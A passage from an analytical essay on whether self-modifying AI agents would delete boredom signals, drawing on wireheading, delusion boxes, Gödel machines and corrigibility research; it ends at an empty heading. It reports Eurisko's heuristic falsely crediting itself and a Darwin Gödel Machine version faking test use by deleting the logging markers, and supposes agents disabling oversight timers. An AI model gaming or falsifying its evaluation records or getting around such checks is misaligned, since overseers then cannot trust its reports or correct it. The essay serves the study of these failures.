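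Suppose first that an agent's utility function ranks monotonous histories lower, whatever they produce. A realistic agent keeps this preference because, like any mind that already values novelty, it already wants to avoid a repetitive future. But it may not keep the boredom signal. In the model, a utility function can depend on what the agent does and observes but not on which parts it has, so something like Peer's exoself could satisfy the preference just as well as the signal.

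If the utility function counts only faults found, a realistic agent keeps the signal for as long as it expects to find more faults with it than without it. Everitt and colleagues note that designers can make an agent explore by adding random actions or Thompson sampling. But these methods usually lower the utility the agent itself expects, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. It may likewise remove a boredom signal that overrides its calculations. An agent with a dogmatic prior, for example, would see the signal as a defect in its code that repeatedly pushes it toward hell, a state in which it never receives reward again.

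A hedonistic agent has the simplest reason to delete an unpleasant signal, because its future self will score every monotonous day higher without the penalty. Pearce's proposal to keep all feelings above zero wouldn't remove this incentive, because boredom would still make a pleasant day less pleasant. If the agent could edit everything, it would do better to set its utility to the maximum, so boredom is the obvious target only when the penalty is all it can change. Everitt and colleagues think that agents built to maximise reward at each step, as in reinforcement learning, would have this kind of incentive.

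Agents that choose their own goals are a harder case. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that an agent rewarded for reaching goals would keep choosing the nearest easy one. Gershman's remedy is to have it choose by expected prediction error, which comes to

U = V − V̂

Here V is the reward the agent will actually get by pursuing a goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of V. A goal worth 10 that the agent expects to be worth 4 scores 6. Once the agent has learned what the goal is worth, the score falls to 0 and the agent chooses another goal, so the rule for choosing goals includes a kind of boredom.

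The rule is also fairly hard to cheat. An agent that made everything rewarding would come to expect the reward, and every goal would score 0. Gershman adds that an agent could inflate its errors by learning more slowly, but it would then get less reward. However, the agents in this model choose their goals, not the rule. An agent that could edit its own memory might erase its estimate of a goal and keep the skill of reaching it. The goal would then score 10 every time, and the agent would never get bored with it.

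### The break-even point

For an agent that treats boredom as a tool, the decision comes down to three numbers. The signal has a cost in each period, c, because it sometimes makes the agent leave too early. Without the signal there is a chance, p, that the agent becomes fixated during the period, and a loss, L, if it does. If the signal prevents every fixation, the agent should keep it when

p × L > c

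Suppose the fault-finder's signal makes it miss 2 faults a month. If it became fixated, it would miss 40 before an engineer noticed and redirected it.

| Estimated chance of fixation each month | Expected loss without the signal | Gain from keeping the signal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 faults | +6 | Keep |
| 10% | 4 faults | +2 | Keep |
| 5% | 2 faults | 0 | Either |
| 2% | 0.8 faults | −1.2 | Delete |
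| 1% | 0.4 faults | −1.6 | Delete |

The break-even chance is c / L, or 5 per cent. If the signal prevented only half of the fixations, the break-even chance would be 10 per cent.

The loss depends heavily on whether anyone would notice. If nobody did, and the program missed 40 faults a month for ten years, it would miss 4,800 faults in total. The break-even chance in the first month would then be about 1 in 2,400. A program that works unsupervised should therefore be much slower to delete its boredom signal than one that an engineer checks every month.

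The choice also changes as the program revises its estimate of p. Suppose it uses Laplace's rule, which gives the chance of fixation as 1/(n + 2) after n months without fixation. The estimate starts at 50 per cent and falls to 10 per cent after eight months and 5 per cent after eighteen. The program deletes the signal after the nineteenth month.

But the signal was on for all nineteen months. If it prevents every fixation, the program will have the same clean record whether its risk without the signal is 1 per cent or 50, so the record can't show that the signal is safe to remove. The program could estimate the risk better by counting the months in which the signal moved it on and the next module turned out to be much richer. If that happened in 4 months out of 20, the risk might be nearer 20 per cent, and the program should keep the signal. This count may be too high, since the program might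 have moved on anyway.

### Judging the signal with the model it corrects

The program still has to decide which of those moves prevented a fixation, and it does so with the same model it uses to choose modules. This is the main difficulty with letting an agent decide whether it needs boredom. A program becomes fixated when its model wrongly rates its current module above the others. If the model is wrong about the other modules, the program will probably also underestimate what it loses by ignoring them, so the programs that most need the signal are among the most likely to delete it.

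Suppose there are a hundred programs like the fault-finder, and each estimates its risk at 1 per cent a month. Ninety are right. The other ten have a blind spot, and their true risk is 50 per cent. According to the table, all hundred should delete the signal. If they do, the ninety gain 1.6 faults a month each, or 144 in total. The other ten each save 2 faults but lose 20, a net loss of 18 each, or 180 in total. The group therefore finds 36 fewer faults a month, even though 90 per cent of the decisions were correct.

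A program that knew these figures could do better by ignoring its own estimate. It can't tell whether it is one of the ten, so it should put its risk at the group average of 5.9 per cent. That is just above the break-even point, so it should keep the signal. The program still needs its own reasoning to use the figures, but a record of how similar programs have done is less exposed to its blind spot than its own view of the modules.

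Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens to the theorem about realistic agents when the agents are imperfect. They found that an agent whose choices are slightly worse than the best available can deteriorate exponentially, while one that chooses perfectly but has slightly false beliefs loses no more, in the worst case, than it would if it couldn't edit itself.

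Discounting explains the difference. Suppose that an agent's plan, as judged at the start, can fall short of the best one by at most ε. A loss at step t counts for only γ^(t − 1) as much at the start, where γ is the discount factor, so the loss that the agent could suffer by then is

ε / γ^(t − 1)

up to the most it could ever have gained, which is 1 / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the agent could be losing about 1 point out of a possible 10 by step 23, and all 10 by step 45. By contrast, if its only flaw were beliefs that were off by up to one percentage point, the loss would never exceed about 1.7.

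These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. But deleting a boredom signal could cause a delayed loss, because the saving starts at once and the fixation may come much later. If the fault-finder discounted future losses by a tenth for each month of delay, missing 40 faults two years from now would count as missing only about 3 today.

Whether the loss compounds depends partly on why the program gets stuck. If it wrongly believes that the other modules are empty, the limit on losses from false beliefs applies. If it could work out that another module is better but doesn't search its options well enough, the exponential result for imperfect choice applies. Real fixations could easily involve both problems.

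Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent wouldn't necessarily protect itself by taking its own imperfection into account, because its reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent that understood its own limits better than it understood the rest of the world would be more reluctant to edit itself.

Independent evidence is a more promising remedy. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies learners that modify themselves whenever doing so improves their score on limited data. In one example, a learner uses polynomials to sort points on a line into two classes, and can switch to more complicated polynomials if they raise its score. With ten points, a polynomial of degree nine can match any set of labels, even random ones, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the learner will do on new points.

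Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn only if there is a limit on the complexity of all the models it could adopt. They propose accepting an edit if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the agent's models within a complexity limit. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent's edits could make it increasingly resistant to later updates, until feedback no longer has any effect.

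The theorem doesn't apply directly to boredom. Deleting the signal doesn't make the program's models more complicated, and the proof assumes that examples arrive at random from a fixed source, whereas the fault-finder chooses where to look. But separate data is even more important when the program chooses its own modules. If it never leaves one module, it will collect plenty of evidence about that module but none about the faults it is missing in others. An engineer could instead pick ten modules at random and compare how many faults the program finds in them with and without its boredom signal.

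### Trials, undoing and timers

The program could also switch the signal off for a month and see what happens, but a single trial is weak evidence about a rare problem. If the risk of a fixation is 5 per cent a month, 95 per cent of one-month trials will end without one. The program would need 59 months to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fixation. Even at a risk of 20 per cent, it would need 14 months.

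Running copies of the program can shorten this test. Fifty-nine copies without the boredom signal could each work for a month on different parts of the code, alongside 59 with it. Comparing the faults they found, rather than their opinions, would show whether the signal helps even if every copy had the same blind spot. Someone other than the program should choose the parts, or all the copies may avoid the modules where they would get stuck.

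An agent that runs trials also needs a rule for acting on the results. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal, lets an agent adopt a goal of its own without asking only under certain conditions. For example, the change must be reversible, be limited in time or budget, have a measure of success, and give the agent no new permissions. These conditions would rule out permanently deleting the boredom signal but could allow the fault-finder to switch it off for two weeks of safety checks.

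Reversibility is useful only if something prompts the agent to reverse the edit. A fixated program that has set its boredom to zero could restore it with one command, but it has no reason to. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the *success-story algorithm* from earlier work, which periodically reviews an agent's edits and undoes those that haven't been followed by a lasting increase in its rate of reward. If the fault-finder's rate had dropped from 4 faults a day to 3 since it deleted its boredom signal, this check would restore the signal. But the agent's own policy helps decide when the checks happen, so a program that had edited itself badly might also delay them.

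A timer outside the agent's control would keep an agent that has turned off its boredom signal from working in one place indefinitely. For a program that looks for faults in software, the timer could restore the signal every thirty days or make the program spend a day in a module it hasn't opened. The program would then have to look elsewhere occasionally, however confident it was. If it was right to stay where it was, it would find a few fewer faults each month.

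The fault-finder might still gain control of the timer. Omohundro warns that a capable agent will treat any barrier to useful self-modification as a problem to solve. Even an agent that felt revulsion at editing its own code could build a second agent to do the work in its place. If the fault-finder estimates its risk at 1 per cent, it will also expect the timer to make it miss faults, so it has the same reason to disable the timer as it had to delete the signal.

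So a timer works only if the agent can't get around it or doesn't want to. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes the second approach, describing a way to modify an agent's goal so that the agent has no incentive to resist updates to it. An agent modified this way might let its designers turn its boredom back on even when it expected to do better without boredom. Realistic agents don't have this property by default. Everitt and colleagues note that such agents would resist their designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function.

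### Allowing only proven improvements

A stricter safeguard is to allow an edit only when the agent can prove that the edit is an improvement. This is the rule in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. It then searches for a rewrite and a proof that making that rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving its code alone and continuing to search.

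The proof has to account for all later rewrites, because continuing to search might lead to a better one. Schmidhuber therefore proves that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its utility function and provided that its axioms are consistent. The machine can change its utility function, but only if the new one is better by the old one's standards, much as a realistic agent would.

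A fault-finder built like this could delete its boredom signal only after proving that its expected number of faults found would be higher without it. With the figures in the table, that means proving that the risk of fixation is below 5 per cent a month. A clean record wouldn't be enough. The rule protects whatever the designers put in at the start, so the program would also keep a bad signal if it couldn't prove the signal was bad. If the designers had left boredom out, the program would need a proof before adding it.

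Schmidhuber also describes a looser rule that allows any rewrite the machine can prove won't make things worse. Under this rule, the machine could delete a signal that it can prove never turns on.

The machine has to ignore improvements that it can't prove, or can't prove in the time it has. A bigger problem for boredom is that requiring proof protects the signal from careless reasoning, but a valid proof can still start from false axioms. If the axioms imply that the other modules contain no faults, the machine can correctly deduce that looking in them is a waste of time, and delete the signal. A better proof searcher would only make this happen sooner.

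Schmidhuber gives the example of a world where such a machine gets the most reward by repeating one action forever, as quickly as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This is the right decision if the world never changes, but if the machine's axioms are wrong about that, it no longer has the software it would need to discover the mistake.

The result could be different if the machine were rewarded for learning as well as for the task. Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) suggests using a Gödel machine to choose a curious agent's actions. If the utility function includes a reward for learning, the machine can delete its curiosity only by proving that doing so is better according to that function.

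Systems that people have built use tests where the Gödel machine uses proofs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement impractical and describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and then tests the new version on programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of versions that run and can still edit code. It can build on any of them, so a version that does worse than its parent may still lead to better ones.

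A test can still miss an edit that helps now and causes trouble later. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole line of descent is. Under that search, a version that scored well today because it had deleted its boredom signal could lose out if its descendants kept getting stuck. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents also edit the procedure that proposes and applies their modifications, which was fixed in the original system.

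In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't edit the process that maintains the archive and chooses which version to develop next. That gives the system some protection against fixation even if its agents have none. A version that deletes its own boredom signal may get stuck, but the process can choose an ancestor that still has the signal.

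## Whether boredom protects against wireheading

The process that manages the archive relies on scores, so it can't protect against an agent that raises its score without doing better work. Boredom might protect against this. A wireheading agent gives itself the maximum reward every day, and because every day is the same, it has nothing left to learn. A boredom signal should eventually make it tire of this and return to acting in the world.

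*Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, another page from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects a similar hope because an AI wouldn't experience boredom by default. But designers could build in a boredom signal that responds to constant input, and the question is whether that would be enough to prevent wireheading.

Animals are a discouraging precedent because, as Pearce learned, they never tire of direct stimulation to the brain's pleasure centres.

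### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any observation before it arrives. The fault-finder's box might be a script that rewrites test reports before the program reads them.

Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. All four are ideal planners like AIXI and differ mainly in what they maximise.

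| Agent | What it maximises | What it has the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward, which arrives with each observation | The maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, as soon as possible | The shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeker | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Anything it can predict |
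| Knowledge-seeker | How many possible worlds it has ruled out, weighted by their probability | Nothing, most of the time |

The reward-seeker needs to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward the agent expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that a world without a box always pays the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box by the time that

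P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns a reward of 0.4, the threshold is 62.5 per cent, rising to about 91 per cent if it earns 0.9. An agent that already does well needs more evidence, but it still ends up using the box unless honest work earns the maximum reward.

The goal-seeker can succeed only once, and each step it takes halves the value of success. Suppose its goal is to see a report that every module is clean, which takes ten steps of real work or two steps with the box. Real work is then worth at most 1/1,024 and the box at least P/4, where P is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. The agent therefore uses the box if P is greater than 1/256.

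The prediction-seeker's goal is to stop making mistakes. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. If the agent gave the true world a starting probability of one in a million, it might make about 20 errors before identifying it. But if the worlds with a delusion box had a combined probability of 1 in 8, it would need only about three errors to learn that it has a box. It can then have the box show the same letter forever, so that all its later predictions are correct.

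A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing by programming a delusion box to control what it sees. Suppose it starts by considering 1,000 possible worlds equally likely, 100 of which contain a delusion box. Finding the box leaves only those 100. Whatever it programs the box to show, it would see the same thing in all 100, so it can't rule any out. Looking at the real world might rule out half. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau says the agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would introduce.

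Ring and Orseau present most of this as arguments, not full proofs. They argue only that a knowledge-seeker that already knows how its environment works won't use the box consistently, and they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. They also note that requiring proof, as a Gödel machine does, wouldn't stop an agent from using the box, since a reward-seeker could correctly prove that the box yields more reward.

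The knowledge-seeker has no reward to inflate, so it never values what the box offers. It does lose interest in anything that has stopped teaching it, which seems to support the hopeful argument, but it doesn't need to try the box and get bored in order to reject it. An agent that cares about both reward and boredom is in a different position, because it does have a reward to inflate.

### Guarding the box

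A reward-seeker might also return to the world for a reason unrelated to boredom. Ring and Orseau consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. For an agent that already gets the maximum reward from its box, the only remaining risk is losing the ability to use it. They argue that, in a simplified case, such an agent behaves exactly like a *survival agent*, whose only aim is to keep its original code. It would still watch the world, but only for threats to that code.

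A survival agent may also permanently stop exploring. Suppose one of its two actions is safe and the other deletes its code for one step before restoring it. After enough bad experiences, the agent never tries the second action again. If that action later became harmless, or even useful, the agent wouldn't find out. It is stuck in much the same way as AIXI with a dogmatic prior, and a boredom signal could make it explore again only by overriding its calculations.

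### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a well-known theory of the brain, holds that living things act to minimise surprise. Critics object that if this were true, people would behave like the prediction-seeker and find a dark, unchanging room to stay in. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's version of the objection ends with "There's more to life than that," as quoted in the book review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

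Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the dark-room objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The standard reply is that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, explain that people have built-in expectations, such as not going hungry or thirsty, so a person starving in a dark room would be in a very surprising state even though every sensation there was predictable. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat, by contrast, might be happy to stay in the room.

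Schwartenbeck and colleagues also explain why such a creature would seek variety. They score a plan by how closely its likely outcomes match the outcomes the creature expects to reach, which comes to

value = variety of outcomes + expected utility

Variety here means entropy, and the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to ending up there. A pattern of choices is scored by adding its entropy to its expected utility. Suppose someone expects to eat chocolate half the time and nuts half the time. Always eating chocolate scores −0.69, while alternating evenly scores 0. If they expect chocolate 99 per cent of the time, always eating it scores −0.01 and alternating evenly scores about −1.6. People should therefore want variety when they like several things about equally, and Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest this is why variety matters more to people buying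 chocolate bars than to people buying cars.

The reply works for people, but Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker has no such expectations. It counts every correct prediction equally, so it would do perfectly well in a dark room. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent that wanted to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did. A knowledge-seeker would see no value in that.

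Giving the prediction-seeker human expectations would keep it out of the dark room but not out of the delusion box. If it expected meals and varied scenery, it could program the box to show them. Hunger would normally interrupt the illusion for a living creature, but the box can replace that signal too.

It is also unclear how much the reply explains. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several worries, including whether such a general theory has any empirical content. If someone can explain any behaviour by adding an expectation that fits it, the theory doesn't predict who will leave the room. Whether a boredom signal gets an agent to leave would then depend mostly on the particular expectations its designer chooses.

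### Hooked on noise

Orseau told Muehlhauser, however, that the 2011 version of the knowledge-seeker works properly only in worlds without randomness. In other worlds, the agent may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he said could well be called self-delusion. The agent might therefore use its delusion box after all if the box could draw on a source of true randomness.

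Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate two reasons why an agent can't be sure what it will see next:

probability of an observation = Σ w(ν) × ν(observation)

The sum runs over all the worlds the agent considers possible, where w(ν) is how strongly it believes it is in world ν and ν(observation) is how likely the observation is in that world. An observation can be hard to predict because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, or because the world itself is random. An entropy-seeking agent rewards itself for improbable observations of either kind, while an information-seeking agent rewards itself only for becoming more certain about which world it is in.

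Suppose the fault-finder thinks there is an even chance that a module contains faults, and one test will settle the question. The result is worth one bit to both an entropy-seeker and an information-seeker. A screen that shows one of 1,024 equally likely random images is worth ten bits to the entropy-seeker, so it watches the screen. The information-seeker runs the test because the images don't depend on whether the module has faults, which makes them worth nothing to it.

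Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, showed this with small working approximations of these agents. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", the agents start in a maze beside a tile that produces random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents stayed with the noise and stopped exploring, while an information-seeking agent explored normally. Without the noisy tile, and with a flexible model of the maze, the information-seeking agent had visited an average of 98.8 per cent of the reachable places after 200 steps, over 50 runs, compared with 86.9 and 72.7 per cent for the entropy-seeking agents.

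Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) that an ideal information-seeker doesn't mistake noise for information and avoids traps it can't escape. Orseau expected it to move on from one source of information, explore elsewhere and come back later, so that it wouldn't be "a monomaniac agent". People want much the same behavior from a boredom signal.

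But an information-seeker isn't designed to do tasks for people. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents it as an advantage that these agents need no teacher to set their tasks. A fault-finder built this way would lose interest in a module once it could predict every test result, whether or not it had reported the faults. In another of Aslanides's mazes, where one tile dispensed rewards at random, the information-seeker wandered aimlessly once it knew where that tile was.

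The entropy-seekers stayed on the reward tile and collected more reward than an agent designed to seek reward. Aslanides couldn't explain why the reward-seeker did so badly, and mentioned a possible bug. The entropy-seekers did well because the only source of noise in that maze was also the only source of reward, which can't be assumed in other environments.

### Varied wireheading

Designers who want work done would therefore have to add boredom to an agent that also seeks reward. Suppose the fault-finder gets a reward of 0.4 for each day of honest work and 1 for each day with a box that can show only one perfect report. Boredom reduces the reward by 0.2 on the second day in a row with the box, by 0.4 on the third, and so on. A day of honest work resets the penalty to zero.

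| Days with the box before each day of work | Average reward per day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.64 |

The program does best by spending two days in every three with the box. The hopeful argument is right that boredom sends it back to the world, but the program stays there only until the box is rewarding again. Even a penalty that removed the whole reward from the second day onwards would leave it wireheading half the time.

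BayesExp, an agent that Aslanides describes, would probably behave similarly. It normally seeks reward but switches to seeking information for a while whenever it expects to learn enough. With a delusion box, it would probably leave the box repeatedly to explore the world and spend the rest of its time with the box.

The program could avoid even these interruptions by having the box vary what it shows. What the box would need to show depends on what triggers the boredom signal:

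| What triggers boredom | What the box can show to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Falling reward | The maximum reward, unchanged |
| Repetition | Invented reports in a changing order |
| Low prediction error | Random noise |
| No learning progress | Patterns the agent hasn't yet learned |

A boredom signal triggered by falling reward gives no protection, because the reward in the box never falls. A signal triggered by repetition would stop the fault-finder from reading the same perfect report every day, but the fault-finder could invent a new list of faults each morning and give itself full marks for finding them. It would then get the full reward of 1 a day without ever going back to work.

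Learning progress is the hardest trigger to satisfy. An ideal planner knows in advance what any program it writes will produce, so it can't teach itself anything with the box. Real agents can't see that far ahead. A person can write a short program that generates chess problems and then spend years learning to solve them. The fault-finder could likewise have its box generate artificial software with increasingly subtle faults. It would keep learning, so its boredom signal would stay off, but no real software would improve.

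Boredom could still help an agent whose delusion box is less flexible. The extra action in Hou and colleagues' driving task was in effect a delusion box that showed only noise, and the agent with a learning-progress signal mostly kept exploring despite it. But that agent couldn't program the box to show something more interesting or edit its own boredom signal.

### Removing the boredom first

An agent that can edit its drives has a simpler way to enjoy the box without interruption. If the fault-finder deletes its boredom signal before turning on the box, it gets 1 a day instead of 0.73. Alternatively, it could raise the constant in *Against Against Boredom*'s formula until a day without improvement felt blissful. An agent that scores each day by the utility function it will have on that day has good reason to make edits like these.

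Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a related kind of tampering in simple learning agents. Each agent had three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The needs grew over time, and the agent earned a reward for relieving them. The need for new views works much like boredom, since it grows when the agent keeps seeing the same things. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero.

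This reward has a cap, which some people would expect to make it safe. Each need starts at 0.5, and the total drive is the sum of their squares, 0.75. The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive has just fallen, so

total reward = drive at the start − drive at the end

An agent can collect at most 0.75 in this way, however often it resets its needs. There was a separate reward for solving the task, which meant finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. In the layouts Metoyer checked, the best routes involved one or two resets and then the solution, for a total of at least 1.46. An agent that solved the task could therefore earn about twice as much as one that only kept its needs low.

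The agents didn't learn to do this. Across four settings, they solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In one setting, Metoyer also tried penalizing the agent for each reset.

| Setup | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |

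The needs helped agents that couldn't tamper with them, but agents that could reset their needs without penalty did worse than agents with no needs. They hadn't become addicted to the reset. In two of the four settings, they used it less often than an agent choosing at random would have. Metoyer concludes, more cautiously, that they never learned the task and kept acting almost randomly. Their needs stayed close to zero, so picking up the key or opening the door presumably brought too little relief to guide them.

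The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of boredom, because the reset also removed the other two needs. The need for new views didn't help much by itself. Agents with only that need solved 11 of 20 test runs when it grew slowly and none when it grew four times as fast, while agents with a simple bonus for unfamiliar views solved 17. Still, Metoyer's results suggest that a drive an agent can switch off with little penalty may be worse than no drive, and that a modest penalty can prevent this. For this to work in a self-modifying agent, the agent would also have to be unable to edit the penalty.

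Another safeguard is to define the agent's utility by its model of the world instead of by its observations, as Hibbard (2013) proposes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He says this is why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that he would stop caring about his health and his family, and he cares about them now. A fault-finder built this way would value the faults it expected to find in the real software, and would know that rewriting its reports wouldn't find any more. It does need an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that agents with inaccurate models will fail in simpler ways first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

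This agent doesn't need boredom to keep it out of the box. A planner that cares only about the reward it observes would delete its boredom. One that also dislikes monotonous observations could keep that dislike and satisfy it with a box that produces varied observations. So it is hard to find an agent that boredom would protect among those that plan well and can edit themselves freely. Boredom is more likely to protect agents that learn by habit, since they might leave a dull box before they got used to it.

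### Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Two real self-modifying systems have tampered with the records used to score them. The older one is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It searched for new ideas using rules of thumb called heuristics, which it could also write and change. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat reported that one new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. He found that after other heuristics discovered something valuable, it added its own name to the list of discoverers.

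A boredom signal triggered by falling reward wouldn't have caught the heuristic taking credit for others' discoveries, because the heuristic's worth kept rising. A signal triggered by repetition might have caught it by monitoring the heuristic's actions, which were the same every time, but not by monitoring the discoveries credited to it, which were always new. The best trigger would have been a lack of discoveries of its own. But to detect that, Eurisko would have needed an accurate record of which heuristic had made each discovery, and the heuristic was falsifying that record.

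The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar in 2025. Its agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run software tests, so the researchers had the system try to fix this. They scored each version using markers in its logs that showed when it had used a tool. One version kept making false claims but got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, which left the checking program with nothing to detect.

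Boredom would have helped even less here, because the damage came from a single edit and not from a repeated activity. A perfect score cannot improve, so a signal based on progress might eventually have sent the search elsewhere. But it would have done the same if the version had actually solved the problem, so the researchers could not have used it to detect that the score was false.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other reward hacking, which exploits a measure that poorly reflects what people want. Better measures can fix that kind of reward hacking, but preventing wireheading requires designs in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them. Lenat reached much the same solution for Eurisko. Its heuristics could have edited any ordinary safeguard, including a boredom signal, so he put a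 small amount of code where they couldn't change it.

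## Whether boredom wears away long-term goals

A boredom signal that an agent can't edit could still change what the agent pursues, because some jobs never end. Suppose an agent has to watch a nuclear reactor for twenty years, reading the same gauges every hour. It will make about 175,000 rounds and find nothing wrong on nearly all of them. If the signal lowers the value the agent places on whatever it repeats, the agent will come to value these rounds less. It might then also place less value on honest reporting, or on keeping the reactor safe.

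This could happen quickly. Suppose a round is worth 10 to the agent at first, and each repetition takes off 1 per cent of the remaining value. Writing "normal" in the log without reading the gauges is worth 1, because it frees the agent to do something else. After 230 rounds, or less than ten days, the boredom penalty has made an honest round worth less than an invented one, even though the agent never decided to stop caring about safety.

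### Methods, subgoals and final goals

How much harm boredom does depends on what the agent gets bored with. An agent whose goal is to keep a reactor safe might tire of measuring the coolant flow with one meter. It can then use another, which might reveal a fault in the first. If it tires of watching the coolant and starts inspecting welds, the harm depends on whether anything else is watching the coolant. Boredom does the most harm if the agent tires of keeping the reactor safe, because it then abandons the goal itself.

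The agent can compare two meters by how well they measure the flow, and coolant with welds by how much each matters for safety. But it has no higher standard for comparing safety with some other final goal. Any replacement for its final goal is worse when judged by that goal, which is also why Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents keep their utility functions. So boredom can lead to an improvement by the agent's own standards only if the agent is bored with a method or a subgoal.

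People often keep a goal while the method bores them. Wolff and colleagues quote Veikko Karvonen, a medallist in the 1956 Olympic marathon, who called marathon running "monotonous, heavy, and exhausting". In their unpublished pilot data, team athletes found individual training more boring than training for their main sport, perhaps because a running drill gives them little feedback about scoring goals. But boredom can still hinder people who keep their goals. Wolff and colleagues also cite a study in which professional athletes struggled with boredom and performed worse because of it.

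A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* described boredom as a chorus of agents in the brain, each complaining that the current activity hasn't recently helped with its own goal. On this view, boredom moves people between their goals without weakening any of them. That suits someone who has been neglecting their friends for work, but it suits the reactor agent less well, because a leak could become serious during a few weeks spent on a second goal, such as tidying the records.

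### Drawing the lines

Yudkowsky proposes exempting the lowest and highest levels from boredom. He exempts the lowest because it covers things like breathing, which have too few variations for anyone to avoid repeating them but which more interesting activities depend on. He exempts the highest because it covers things like thinking, which stay the same while leaving an immense range of possibilities open, and which belong to a mind's identity or values. He imagines someone who is discovering the laws of physics, gets bored with changing beliefs to fit observations, and decides to believe anything people write on the message board 4chan. That would be a change, but it would end the discoveries.

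For the reactor agent, the lowest level would include sampling a sensor, and the highest would include safety, honesty and learning from evidence. The levels in between would include choices such as which explanation of a strange vibration to test first. The hourly round is harder to place. It has few variations, but the agent could easily skip it, so it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's description of the lowest level.

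Players don't get bored of making Mario jump, because the jumps serve another goal. This suggests a simpler rule, which would exempt from boredom anything an agent does without thinking on the way to another goal. The hourly round would then be exempt because of its purpose, which seems to suit an artificial agent better. But the agent must notice when a round no longer serves that purpose, for example because someone has disconnected the gauge.

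Yudkowsky also suggests that a mind might stop perceiving its top-level processes, since they never change. An agent that couldn't perceive its goal couldn't get bored with it, but it also couldn't check the goal for mistakes. He doubts that human boredom follows his levels, and expects it to respond to things like predictability, repetition and effort. If he's right, copying human boredom into the reactor agent wouldn't copy the exemptions.

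An agent that can change what it treats as a goal and what it treats as a means could make two mistakes. It could move a favourite routine to the protected top level and never reconsider it, or it could decide that its goal of reactor safety is only a means of supplying electricity, and so replaceable. An agent that understood its own goal wouldn't knowingly make the second mistake, but one that learned its goals from training might be wrong about which of them are final.

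Designers can avoid some of this by limiting the boredom signal to a fixed list of options. If the list has three ways to measure coolant flow and no option to skip the measurement, boredom can change how the agent measures the flow but not whether it does.

### Bonuses that last and bonuses that fade

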